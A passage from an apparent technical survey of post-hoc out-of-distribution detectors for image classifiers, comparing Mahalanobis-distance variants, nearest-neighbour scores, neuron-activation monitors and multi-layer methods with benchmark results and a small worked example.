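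Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax. Multiplying out the formula gives

D_c = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and are equally common, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−D_c / 2). The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each class, which is the form of a logit, so the result is a softmax classifier.

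The reverse doesn't follow, because a network can learn a softmax layer on features of any shape. In the small network, the Gaussian model would give h3 no weight because h3 has the same average in both classes, but the final layer gives it a weight of 2 for class A. The network therefore assigns Q a 98% probability of being an A, even though Q is equally far from both classes. The derivation also shows that a distance-based score keeps the term that cancels in the softmax, which grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction.

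As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax. This shows that the class means are well separated, but it is only weak evidence that the Gaussian model holds at the edges of a class, where the detector's threshold lies.

### Perturbed inputs, several layers and the data that tuned them

The full method has two more steps. The first shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. Lee and colleagues found that this separates ID from OOD images more clearly.

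The other step repeats the calculation at several layers, each with its own class means and covariance matrix. In a convolutional network, the detector first averages each channel over all its positions, so a layer with 64 channels yields 64 numbers. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Scores from earlier layers often worked better than those from the last layer, and later multi-layer detectors build on this observation.

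Lee and colleagues tested each step on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the OOD images. They reported the share of OOD images detected, which is converted to FPR95 in the table.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, perturbed input | 7.74% | 98.30% |
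| Mahalanobis, all layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, perturbed input | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The distance alone beat the softmax but not ODIN. The rest of the gain came from steps that depend on tuned settings, ε and the layer weights. Lee and colleagues tuned these on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then used for testing. They found the weights by training a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart, so the detector learned which layers distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN in particular. A deployed system can't be tuned this way, and it is unfair to compare such a detector with one that has used only ID images.

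The choice of tuning data can matter a lot. When Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on adversarial examples instead of OOD images, FPR95 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. They remark that this version even beats ODIN tuned on OOD images, which is true in 15 of their 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD set, and they include the CIFAR-100 example, where ODIN's FPR95 was 37.3%.

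*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites reports that tuning a detector on an OOD validation set biases it towards that set. The paper omits the weighted sum over layers because finding the best weights requires OOD data. Most researchers now use only the features from the penultimate layer, so results for "the Mahalanobis detector" can refer to quite different methods. A study of critical detection paths, which follow one chosen neuron per layer, uses a reduced version of the Mahalanobis detector as its baseline.

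The full method also detected adversarial examples. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 95.84% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 82.23% for the best earlier detector. When Lee and colleagues trained the layer weights only on a simpler attack, FGSM, the method still reached 93.90% against Carlini-Wagner. Against the DeepFool attack, training the weights only on FGSM lowered the AUROC from 91.57% to 78.06%.

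### Near-OOD images and the relative distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance is often worse than the softmax at detecting near-OOD images. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared many detectors on ImageNet, averaging over a ResNet-50 and two transformers. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the softmax on Textures, a far-OOD set (89.14% against 82.56%), but a lower one on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set (64.46% against 70.83%).

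Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem to how the squared distance sums contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space, the eigenvectors of Σ. Each contribution is the squared deviation along one direction divided by the variance along it. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, OOD images had clearly larger contributions than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but similar contributions in the rest.

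Those remaining directions still add noise. For Gaussian features, each direction adds 1 on average to an ID image's squared distance, with a variance of 2. Five hundred uninformative directions therefore add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If a near-OOD image's squared distance in the informative directions is 30 larger than a typical ID image's, that excess is smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. For a far-OOD image, the excess may be in the hundreds and remain easy to detect.

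Ren and colleagues' remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the squared distance to this background distribution:

relative distance = min_c D_c − D_0

In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the background Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the class Gaussians, so their contributions cancel and only directions that separate the classes affect the score.

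In the small network, the classes differ only in the balance between h1 and h2, so h3 no longer affects the score. With equal numbers of A and B images, the relative distances are −1.00 for P, 5.78 for Q, 26.36 for R and 5.12 for S. If the features are Gaussian, a threshold of about 2.8 accepts 95% of ID images, so the detector now catches S as well. S and Q score almost the same because both lie about halfway between A and B. But the detector misses an input with features (2, 0, 2), which combines an ordinary A image with a very unusual h3. Its relative distance is −1.00, the same as P's, while its plain distance is 13.16, high enough to be flagged.

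On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%, only slightly above the softmax's 80.14%. On a benchmark of genomic sequences, it raised AUROC from 53.10% to 68.98%. The plain distance had reached 66.19% there early in training but got worse as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative distance improved.

How much the relative distance helps depends on how the network was trained. For a vision transformer pre-trained on a large general image collection, it raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.19% to 79.91%. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance scored 94.42% and the relative distance 93.09%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, leaving little noise to subtract.

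### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The shared covariance matrix causes a different problem when some classes vary more than others. Suppose one feature has a variance of 0.04 in class A and 0.46 in class B, so that the shared variance is 0.25. A point 0.8 from A's mean is four of A's standard deviations away, which is a squared distance of 16. Under the shared variance, its squared distance is only 2.56, well below the one-feature threshold of 3.84.

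Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this happens in real networks and is linked to the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In a SwinV2 transformer trained on ImageNet, feature length varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low suspicion scores whether they were ID or OOD. Detection got worse when they shortened the feature vectors of OOD images and improved when they lengthened them.

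This explains why the Mahalanobis distance can fail on plain black or single-colour images, which should be among the easiest to reject. These images activate the network weakly and so produce short feature vectors. On a set of 17 such synthetic tests, the detector on a SwinV2 network failed 10, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, then computes the class means and covariance matrix from the normalised vectors, so only their directions matter. With this change, the SwinV2 detector failed none of the 17 tests. On NINCO, a near-OOD set whose creators removed images of known classes by hand, the detector's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

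Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 over all of them.

| Detector | Original features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | – |
| Energy score | 53.0% | – |

Subtracting the background distance hardly helped on the original features, and after normalisation it made the average worse. Normalising improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks, all except a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in those transformers already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, so normalising had nothing to correct.

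Dividing by length also discards information. In the small network, P and R both become (1, 0, 0), so any detector that works on normalised features gives them the same score. Q becomes (0, 0, 1), at a right angle to P, and S becomes (0.77, 0.62, 0.15), about 40 degrees away from P. Even if such a detector ranks Q and S correctly, the tie between P and R limits its AUROC to 83%.

An excessive activation in a real network usually changes the feature vector's direction as well as its length. In the ten-unit example used to explain ReAct, the angle between the ordinary image and the OOD image is about 72 degrees, and normalising doesn't change that angle. Normalising makes R indistinguishable from P only because R's features are an exact multiple of P's.

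### MahaVar and the distances to the other classes

All these detectors use only the distance to the nearest class and, in the relative version, the distance to the background. Kim and Yoon noticed that the distances to the other classes are informative too. An ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an OOD image's distances to the class means are more even, so the variance of the distances across classes is higher for ID images. In the small network, using the original features, this variance is 185 for P, 0.46 for S and 0 for Q.

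MahaVar subtracts this variance, multiplied by a tunable constant α, from the Mahalanobis++ suspicion score. On the three ImageNet networks, this raised the average AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64% and lowered FPR95 from 47.42% to 44.74%. AUROC rose from 71.50% to 73.02% on SSB-hard but stayed at about 93.1% on Textures. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an average AUROC of 59.91%.

In the earlier expansion of D_c, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it does not affect the variance, which depends only on the logit-like parts. MahaVar therefore combines a distance with a measure of how strongly the features favour some classes over others. The relative distance also puts more weight on the directions that separate the classes, which fits ActSub's finding that near-OOD detection depends on those directions.

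Kim and Yoon offer a theoretical explanation based on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. An ID image is then close to one mean and about equally far from the others, which makes the variance large. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this arrangement needs at least 999 dimensions. MahaVar raised AUROC by only 0.30 points on ViT-B, which has 768 features, compared with 1.19 on ResNet-50 and 1.20 on Swin-B. These results agree with the theory, but they cover only three networks.

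Tuning again relies on OOD images. Kim and Yoon chose α for each network on validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplied separate images for one of their five test sets. With ResNet-50, α = 0.05 gave a validation AUROC of 92.75%, while α = 0.2 gave 89.30%. A variant that uses a ratio and has no α did about as well as the tuned version on that network, so the tuning may not be essential.

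### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also compare an image with individual training images, without assuming that each class's features follow a particular distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the normalised features of every training image. The suspicion score for a new image is the distance from its normalised features to the k-th closest stored vector. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Because k is greater than 1, a single stray training image can't make an unusual input look familiar.

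On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 29.15% over five OOD datasets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38.02% for the energy score. Its advantage over Mahalanobis came entirely from two datasets of scenes, LSUN and Places365. On LSUN, its FPR95 was 18.50%, compared with 67.73% for Mahalanobis, and the gap on Places365 was similar. Mahalanobis did better on the other three datasets, including SVHN, where its FPR95 was 9.24%, compared with 27.97% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

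Sun and colleagues found that the method doesn't work well without normalisation. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, lowered the average FPR95 to 11.07%, but that version is no longer post-hoc.

The main drawback of the nearest-neighbour detector is its memory use. For CIFAR-10, it stores 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, which take about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis detector stores ten class means and one covariance matrix, which take about one megabyte. With a ResNet-50 and all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the nearest-neighbour detector needs about 10 gigabytes and the Mahalanobis detector about 25 megabytes. Approximate search can keep each lookup fast, but the stored vectors still take up memory.

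Stored features can also be outliers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some training images lie far from the centre of the training features, closer to certain OOD images than to most ID images. An OOD image near one of these outliers can therefore be scored as in-distribution. For each feature dimension, their method finds a range around the mean that contains a chosen percentage of the training values, and moves any stored value outside the range to its nearest edge. Unlike ReAct, it changes only the stored training features, not those of the test image.

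With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping the stored features lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points and added about 4 seconds to a 258-second run. Liu and colleagues present the lower FPR95 as progress on near-OOD images, but Kim and Yoon, following OpenOOD v1.5, count iNaturalist as far-OOD. The result therefore doesn't show that clipping would help on harder sets such as SSB-hard.

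### How much the Gaussian assumption matters

The Gaussian assumption isn't literally true. Features can't be negative after a ReLU, yet a Gaussian with the mean and variance of h2 in class A would have 42% of its values below zero. Sun and colleagues tested a trained network's features for normality and rejected it for every class. But with thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the features are close enough to Gaussian for detection to work.

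Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared one. Their deviation score was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.24 for DeiT3, another transformer, but only 0.05 for one of the vision transformers that normalising didn't help. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that all classes share the same variance, did worse on the two networks with larger deviations. Its average FPR95 was 41.6% on SwinV2 and 39.8% on DeiT3, compared with 25.7% on the vision transformer. Normalising reduced the deviation to 0.12 for SwinV2 and 0.15 for DeiT3, and detection improved on both.

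Modelling each class's shape more accurately may help much less. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, neural networks that can learn densities of many shapes. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 74.91% to 76.10%. With the background subtracted, the flows reached 78.34% and the Gaussians reached 81.01%.

Sun and colleagues attribute their nearest-neighbour detector's lead over Mahalanobis to dropping the Gaussian assumption, but their detector also used normalised features, while Mahalanobis did not. Later tests include Mahalanobis++, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to normalised features. Over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the average FPR95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 66.85% for the original Mahalanobis distance, 78.35% for nearest neighbours and 82.75%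 for Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours kept a small lead over Mahalanobis++, with 91.81% against 90.80%. Variation in feature length seems to have hurt the original Mahalanobis detector more than the Gaussian assumption did.

The best detector still depends on the network and the shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. They also trained a model to shortlist detectors for a new network from eight measurements of neural collapse, which can be computed from that network's training data alone. When they trained it on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another,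 its shortlists cut the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector.

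## Monitors that record which neurons are on

Some detectors use far less information about a layer's activations than distance-based detectors do. They record only whether each neuron is on or off, then check whether training images of the predicted class switched on a similar combination of neurons. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed such a monitor for automated driving. In its example, a network labels a scooter "car", but the scooter switches on a combination of neurons that no car in the training data switched on, so the monitor warns that the training data do not support the label.

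### Storing the patterns

To build the monitor, an engineer picks one ReLU layer near the output and runs the training images through the trained network. Each neuron in that layer is recorded as 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, so each image produces a bit string. For each class, the monitor stores the bit strings of the images that the network classified correctly.

The monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class using the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. It warns if all of these distances exceed γ, a whole number the engineer chooses.

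Cheng and colleagues store the accepted patterns in a binary decision diagram because a plain list would soon become too long. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2. The diagram is a kind of flowchart that tests one neuron at a time and ends in either "accept" or "warn". It keeps only one copy of identical parts and leaves out any test that makes no difference to the outcome. Checking an image takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds.

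The diagram also makes it easy to add patterns close to the stored ones. Suppose the only stored pattern is 001. Dropping the test on the first neuron gives a diagram that accepts 001 and 101. Dropping the second test instead gives one that accepts 001 and 011, and dropping the third gives one that accepts 001 and 000. Merging the three gives a diagram that accepts every pattern within distance 1 of 001, and repeating the procedure extends this to distance 2.

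The size of the diagram depends on the order in which it tests the neurons, and finding the best order is computationally hard. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class's logit. In the penultimate layer, these are the neurons with the largest absolute weights for that class.

### False alarms and misses

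A small γ produces many false alarms, because ordinary new images rarely repeat a stored pattern exactly, while a large γ makes the monitor accept almost every input. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising γ on labelled validation images until a warning is a good sign that the network has made a mistake.

They tested this on a network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. They report percentages, so the counts below assume they used MNIST's standard 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 119 of them.

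| γ | Warnings | On misclassified images | On correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 removes 94% of the false alarms but increases the number of missed errors from 37 to 100. In a second test, on German stop signs, 54.54% of the warnings at γ = 3 were for misclassified images. That figure may rest on only 11 warnings, 6 of them correct, because the reported percentages fit a set of 240 images.

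Neither test included OOD images, so the results show only how well the monitor detects mistakes on familiar data. Cheng and colleagues also stress that a warning is always genuine, meaning that the pattern is certain to lie outside the accepted set. The network may still have classified the input correctly, as it had for 89% of the MNIST warnings at γ = 0.

In the small network, the threshold is 0.3 instead of zero, so faint activations don't count as on. The table gives each input's pattern and its distance from the nearest stored pattern of class A, for two possible sets of stored patterns.

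| Input | Pattern | Distance if only 100 is stored | Distance if 100, 101, 110 and 111 are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 001 | 2 | 1 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| S, weak everywhere | 110 | 1 | 0 |

R has the same pattern as P because tripling h1 leaves it on, so no choice of γ can separate them. The monitor discards activation strength, which is the only unusual thing about R.

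Whether the monitor catches Q and S depends on which patterns the training images produced. If the features are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, h2 exceeds 0.3 in about a third of A images and h3 in about 42%. A realistic training set would therefore contain all four patterns in the last column, and S would pass even at γ = 0. About one A image in 2,700 would have the pattern 001, so with enough training images the monitor would probably accept Q too. More training data can only add accepted patterns, and the monitor treats a pattern from one unusual image the same as a pattern from a thousand ordinary ones.

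### Boxes of permitted values

A monitor can detect R's excess if it stores a range of values for each neuron instead of a bit. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced such a monitor in *Outside the Box*. For each class, they collect the activations of correctly classified training images at a late layer and cluster them by similarity. Within each cluster, they record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a new image if its activations fall inside any of the predicted class's boxes.

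The clusters matter because a single box around scattered groups encloses the empty space between them. More complicated shapes could fit the data more tightly, but Henzinger and colleagues tried some and found the results unconvincing. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, considered other shapes too and kept boxes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

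Suppose the A images in the small network have features within three standard deviations of the class average and form one cluster. The box then covers h1 from 0.3 to 3.3 and h3 up to 1.7. R falls outside because its h1 is 6, and Q because its h1 is 0 and its h3 is 2. S lies inside the box, so the monitor accepts it.

The box monitor, by construction, never rejects an image used to build it. A box has "converged" when no further image of a known class would enlarge it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a monitor with a converged box rejects an image, the image does not belong to the predicted class. But an engineer can't confirm that a box has converged without seeing every possible image of the class.

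Boxes can also support a formal safety proof, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. Proving a property of a whole image network is usually infeasible because there are too many possible images. An engineer can instead try to prove that no activations inside the box lead to an unsafe output, which involves only the layers after the box. While the system runs, the monitor checks that each image's activations are inside the box. The guarantee holds only for images that pass this check, and only for outputs defined in advance as unsafe. It doesn't show that the network has labelled an unfamiliar object correctly.

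### Gaussian ranges and votes

A box has to be large enough to include the most extreme training image. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by allowing each neuron a range of two standard deviations on either side of its average for the class. This range covers about 95% of the training values if the neuron's activations are roughly Gaussian.

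The monitor can't require every neuron to be in range. If 40 neurons were independent and each stayed in range for 95% of images, all 40 would be in range for only 13% of images. The monitor therefore counts the neurons that are in range and raises an alarm if there are too few. In the small network, three neurons are in range for P, two each for R and S, and one for Q. Requiring all three catches every OOD input but would also flag about 14% of ordinary A images.

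Hashemi and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four small-image datasets and used the remaining classes as OOD. They adjusted the voting threshold to give a false-alarm rate similar to that of the boxes. The Gaussian monitor then usually detected at least as many OOD images as the boxes did, with a clear lead on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, monitoring the last hidden layer alone caught 73.5% of OOD images, and monitoring the last four caught 80.0%, with slightly more false alarms.

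Separate ranges for each neuron don't capture which values occur together. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) restored some of this information by dividing each class into clusters, as the box monitor does, and fitting Gaussian ranges to each cluster. They tested the combined monitor with Monitizer, a tool for evaluating such monitors, and counted only images that the network misclassified. The table shows the share of these images that each monitor flagged, for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

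| Monitor | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ranges, last hidden layer | 5.20% | 3.00% | 19.00% |
| Gaussian ranges, previous layer | 10.82% | 8.00% | 19.00% |
| Gaussian ranges with three clusters, last hidden layer | 21.71% | 20.00% | 39.00% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 24.21% | 25.00% | 57.00% |

All the monitors used thresholds that flagged 10% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Randomly flagging 10% of images would score about 10% in every column, so the ranges without clusters did worse than chance on CIFAR-100. Clustering helped a lot, but the combined monitor still missed four out of five CIFAR-100 images.

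The Mahalanobis distance, which already accounts for correlations, beat the combined monitor on six of the eleven kinds of image tested and lost on the other five, which were mostly noisy, blurred or rotated images. Adding clusters to the Mahalanobis distance made it worse. Clusters seem useful mainly as a substitute for the correlations that separate ranges leave out.

### Binary patterns across layers

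Cheng and colleagues' monitor works on fully connected layers, but most of an image network consists of convolutional layers, where a pattern with one bit per neuron would be enormous. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) instead used one bit per channel in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, which appeared at CVPR in 2023. They reduce each channel to one number, usually its largest activation, and count the channel as on if that number is above a chosen percentile.

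A graphics processor then compares the pattern with all the stored training patterns at once, without a decision diagram. This took 8 milliseconds per image on a VGG-16 network and 15 on a ResNet-50, compared with 217 and 86 for the Mahalanobis detector. The distance to the nearest stored pattern is the layer's suspicion score. To combine layers, the detector either adds the scaled distances after subtracting each layer's threshold or takes a majority vote.

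Choosing the layers and percentiles requires a search that uses OOD images. Olber and colleagues tuned the detector on one OOD dataset, tested it on another, and averaged the results over 308 combinations of training, tuning and test sets.

| Detector | AUROC on VGG-16 | AUROC on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns, best configuration | 91.37% | 85.67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.36% | 84.59% |
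| ODIN | 86.50% | 85.61% |
| Energy score | 81.48% | 82.48% |

On average, binary patterns led by three points on VGG-16 but were practically tied with ODIN on ResNet-50. The results also varied widely between training sets. Binary patterns beat the Mahalanobis distance by 8.6 points on VGG-16 trained on TinyImageNet, but trailed ODIN by more than seven points on both architectures when the training set was CIFAR-10.

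Part of the lead may come from how Olber and colleagues chose the configurations for this comparison. They tested 16 configurations for each network on the test sets and used the best ones. On VGG-16, the 16 configurations ranged in accuracy from 79.55% to 83.26%, and most scored below the Mahalanobis detector's 82.29%. Voting over nine layers instead of three raised accuracy by nearly four points on VGG-16 but slightly lowered it on ResNet-50.

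The percentile is hard to choose because the better setting can depend on the kind of OOD image, and an operator can't know in advance which kind will turn up. In their 2023 supplementary material, Olber and colleagues show results from the fifth layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing. With the percentile at 30, the detector separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. At 90, the accuracy was 64% for digits and 79% for noise.

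The paper abbreviates its method, neuron activation patterns, as NAP. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same abbreviation for a nearly opposite method, which relies on how strongly neurons within a channel activate. They observed that ID images are more likely than OOD images to activate a few neurons in a channel very strongly, a difference that is lost when the network averages the channel before its final layer.

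### Neuron activation coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) criticise on/off states for discarding the distribution of each neuron's values. Their alternative, in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, records how often each value occurred in training. It also weights every activation by its influence on the network's confidence. For a neuron with activation z, the state is

state = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z)

D measures how far the softmax probabilities are from an even split between the classes, so it grows as the network becomes more confident. The derivative ∂D/∂z is the rate at which D changes with z. Its product with z is large if the neuron contributes a lot to the network's confidence. The sigmoid function σ maps this product to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how steep the sigmoid is.

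The detector divides this range into bins and counts how many training images put the neuron in each bin. A new image's coverage for that neuron is the count for the bin the image puts it in, divided by a chosen minimum and capped at 1. The detector averages coverage over the neurons in each layer, adds up the layer averages, and marks the image as OOD if the total is low.

In the small network, before the sigmoid, h1, h2 and h3 have values of 1.93, 0 and 0 for P and 0, 0 and 1.93 for Q. Training images rarely give h3 so much influence, so Q gets low coverage on that neuron. R has a value of 6 for h1, which is also outside the usual range, although a steep sigmoid would squeeze 6 and 1.93 to almost the same number. S has values close to zero for all three neurons, which is normal for h1 in B images, for h2 in A images and for h3 in both, so S gets full coverage. The method counts each neuron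 separately and pools all the classes, so it can't detect that the combination is unusual.

Liu, Tian and colleagues tested the method on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets with a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 18.31%, compared with 24.27% for nearest neighbours, the next best method. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 40.14%, compared with 50.74% for ViM, a detector that combines features and logits. Its CIFAR-100 results were weaker on the Places365 scenes, where its AUROC was 73.05%, about ten points below that of the relative Mahalanobis distance.

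On ImageNet, coverage had the best average AUROC over the two networks because it worked on both. On ResNet-50, ASH did slightly better, averaging 95.74% against 95.29% for coverage. On the transformer ViT-B/16, however, ASH fell to about 52%, while coverage reached 93.16%, just ahead of ViM at 92.84%.

Much of this comes from the weighting by influence. In one ImageNet test on the last block of layers, FPR95 was 16.58% with the weighting and 35.72% with plain activations. Both versions kept the full range of values, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a detector loses by recording only whether each neuron is on or off. Using several layers also helped, most of all on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 58.37% with the last block alone to 85.25% with the last two.

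Building the counts takes only about 1,000 training images on the ResNets, but the settings need to be chosen carefully. On CIFAR-10, using only the last block, AUROC was 93.21% with α = 100 but 54.69% with α = 1,000. Liu, Tian and colleagues chose α and two other settings separately for each layer, using OOD validation images. For ImageNet, those images came from the same source as one of the test sets, OpenImage-O, as was also the case for MahaVar.

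### Why a pattern is not a path

An on/off pattern records which neurons fired but not which connections contributed to the output. In S, the pattern 110 marks both h1 and h2 as on, but h2's weight for class A is zero, so it adds nothing to the logit that decides the answer.

The difference also matters between hidden layers. Suppose a neuron receives two activations, each with a weight of 1. The activations are 2 and 0.4 for one image, and 0.4 and 2 for another. The neuron's inputs sum to 2.4 in both cases, and a monitor that records both layers gets the same pattern, with all three neurons on. But the first connection contributes 83% of the sum for one image and only 17% for the other. An effective path keeps the smallest set of connections that supplies a chosen fraction of each active neuron's value, so it could differ between the two images.

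Neuron activation coverage would detect the different strengths in this example, and its product of activation and gradient is similar to a contribution. But it gives each neuron a single number that combines the neuron's influence along all its outgoing connections. If a neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, that number doesn't show which of them carried its influence to the answer.

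## Detectors that follow an input through the layers

Early layers of an image network respond mainly to colour, edges and texture, while late layers respond to the features that separate the classes. A detector that uses only the penultimate layer can therefore miss an image that has a strange texture but the usual features of a known class, and one that uses only an early layer can miss an unfamiliar animal photographed in ordinary light.

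The most useful depth depends on the OOD images. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) relearned the layer weights of the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector for each OOD set. Early layers got the most weight for microscope images of tissue, middle layers for surgical video, and late layers for ImageNet. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet network. The detector reached an average AUROC of 98.49% on the surgical video but only 54.41% on ImageNet, barely better than guessing.

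Several newer detectors avoid such weights and combine layers using training images alone.

### An input's scores as a curve

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an image one score at each of several layers. They treat the sequence of scores, called the image's trajectory, as a curve over depth. "Functional data" in the title refers to functional data analysis, a branch of statistics that treats whole curves as single observations.

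The detector first averages the features of each class's training images at every chosen layer l, which gives the class means μ_l,c. In convolutional layers, it reduces each channel to its largest activation beforehand. An image with features z_l at layer l then gets the score

d_l = Σ_c p_c · (z_l · μ_l,c) / ‖μ_l,c‖

The fraction measures how far the image's features extend in the direction of the class mean. Each class counts in proportion to its softmax probability p_c, so the predicted class usually dominates.

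The detector then divides each d_l by m_l, the largest score of any training image at that layer, which puts all layers on a similar scale. Averaging the scaled training curves gives a reference value ū_l for each layer. The final score is

s = Σ_l ū_l · d_l / m_l

An input with a high score counts as in-distribution. The layers are the outputs of the network's main blocks, the penultimate features and the logits, for a total of six in a ResNet-50. The method uses no OOD images and has no settings to tune.

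The small network can be scored at two places, the features and the logits. Suppose the largest training score is 4 at the features and 8 at the logits, and the averages are 2 and 4, so both reference values are 0.5.

| Input | Score at the features | Score at the logits | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.27 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 1.49 |
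| S, weak everywhere | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.13 |

Q now ranks below P because Q's features point away from both class means, even though its logits look normal. S ranks lowest. R gets the highest score, which counts as safest because only low scores are treated as suspicious. The AUROC is 67%.

On ImageNet, Dadalto and colleagues tested the detector against iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes. With a ResNet-50, its average FPR95 was 25.5%, compared with 32.2% for ReAct, the next best method. With the transformer ViT-B/16, its FPR95 was 55.3%, worse than the best competing detector's 41.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it had the highest average AUROC over seven OOD sets, 96.8% against 94.4% for ReAct. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, it scored 89.4%, slightly below the 89.8% for nearest neighbours.

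### Ordinary scores in an unusual order

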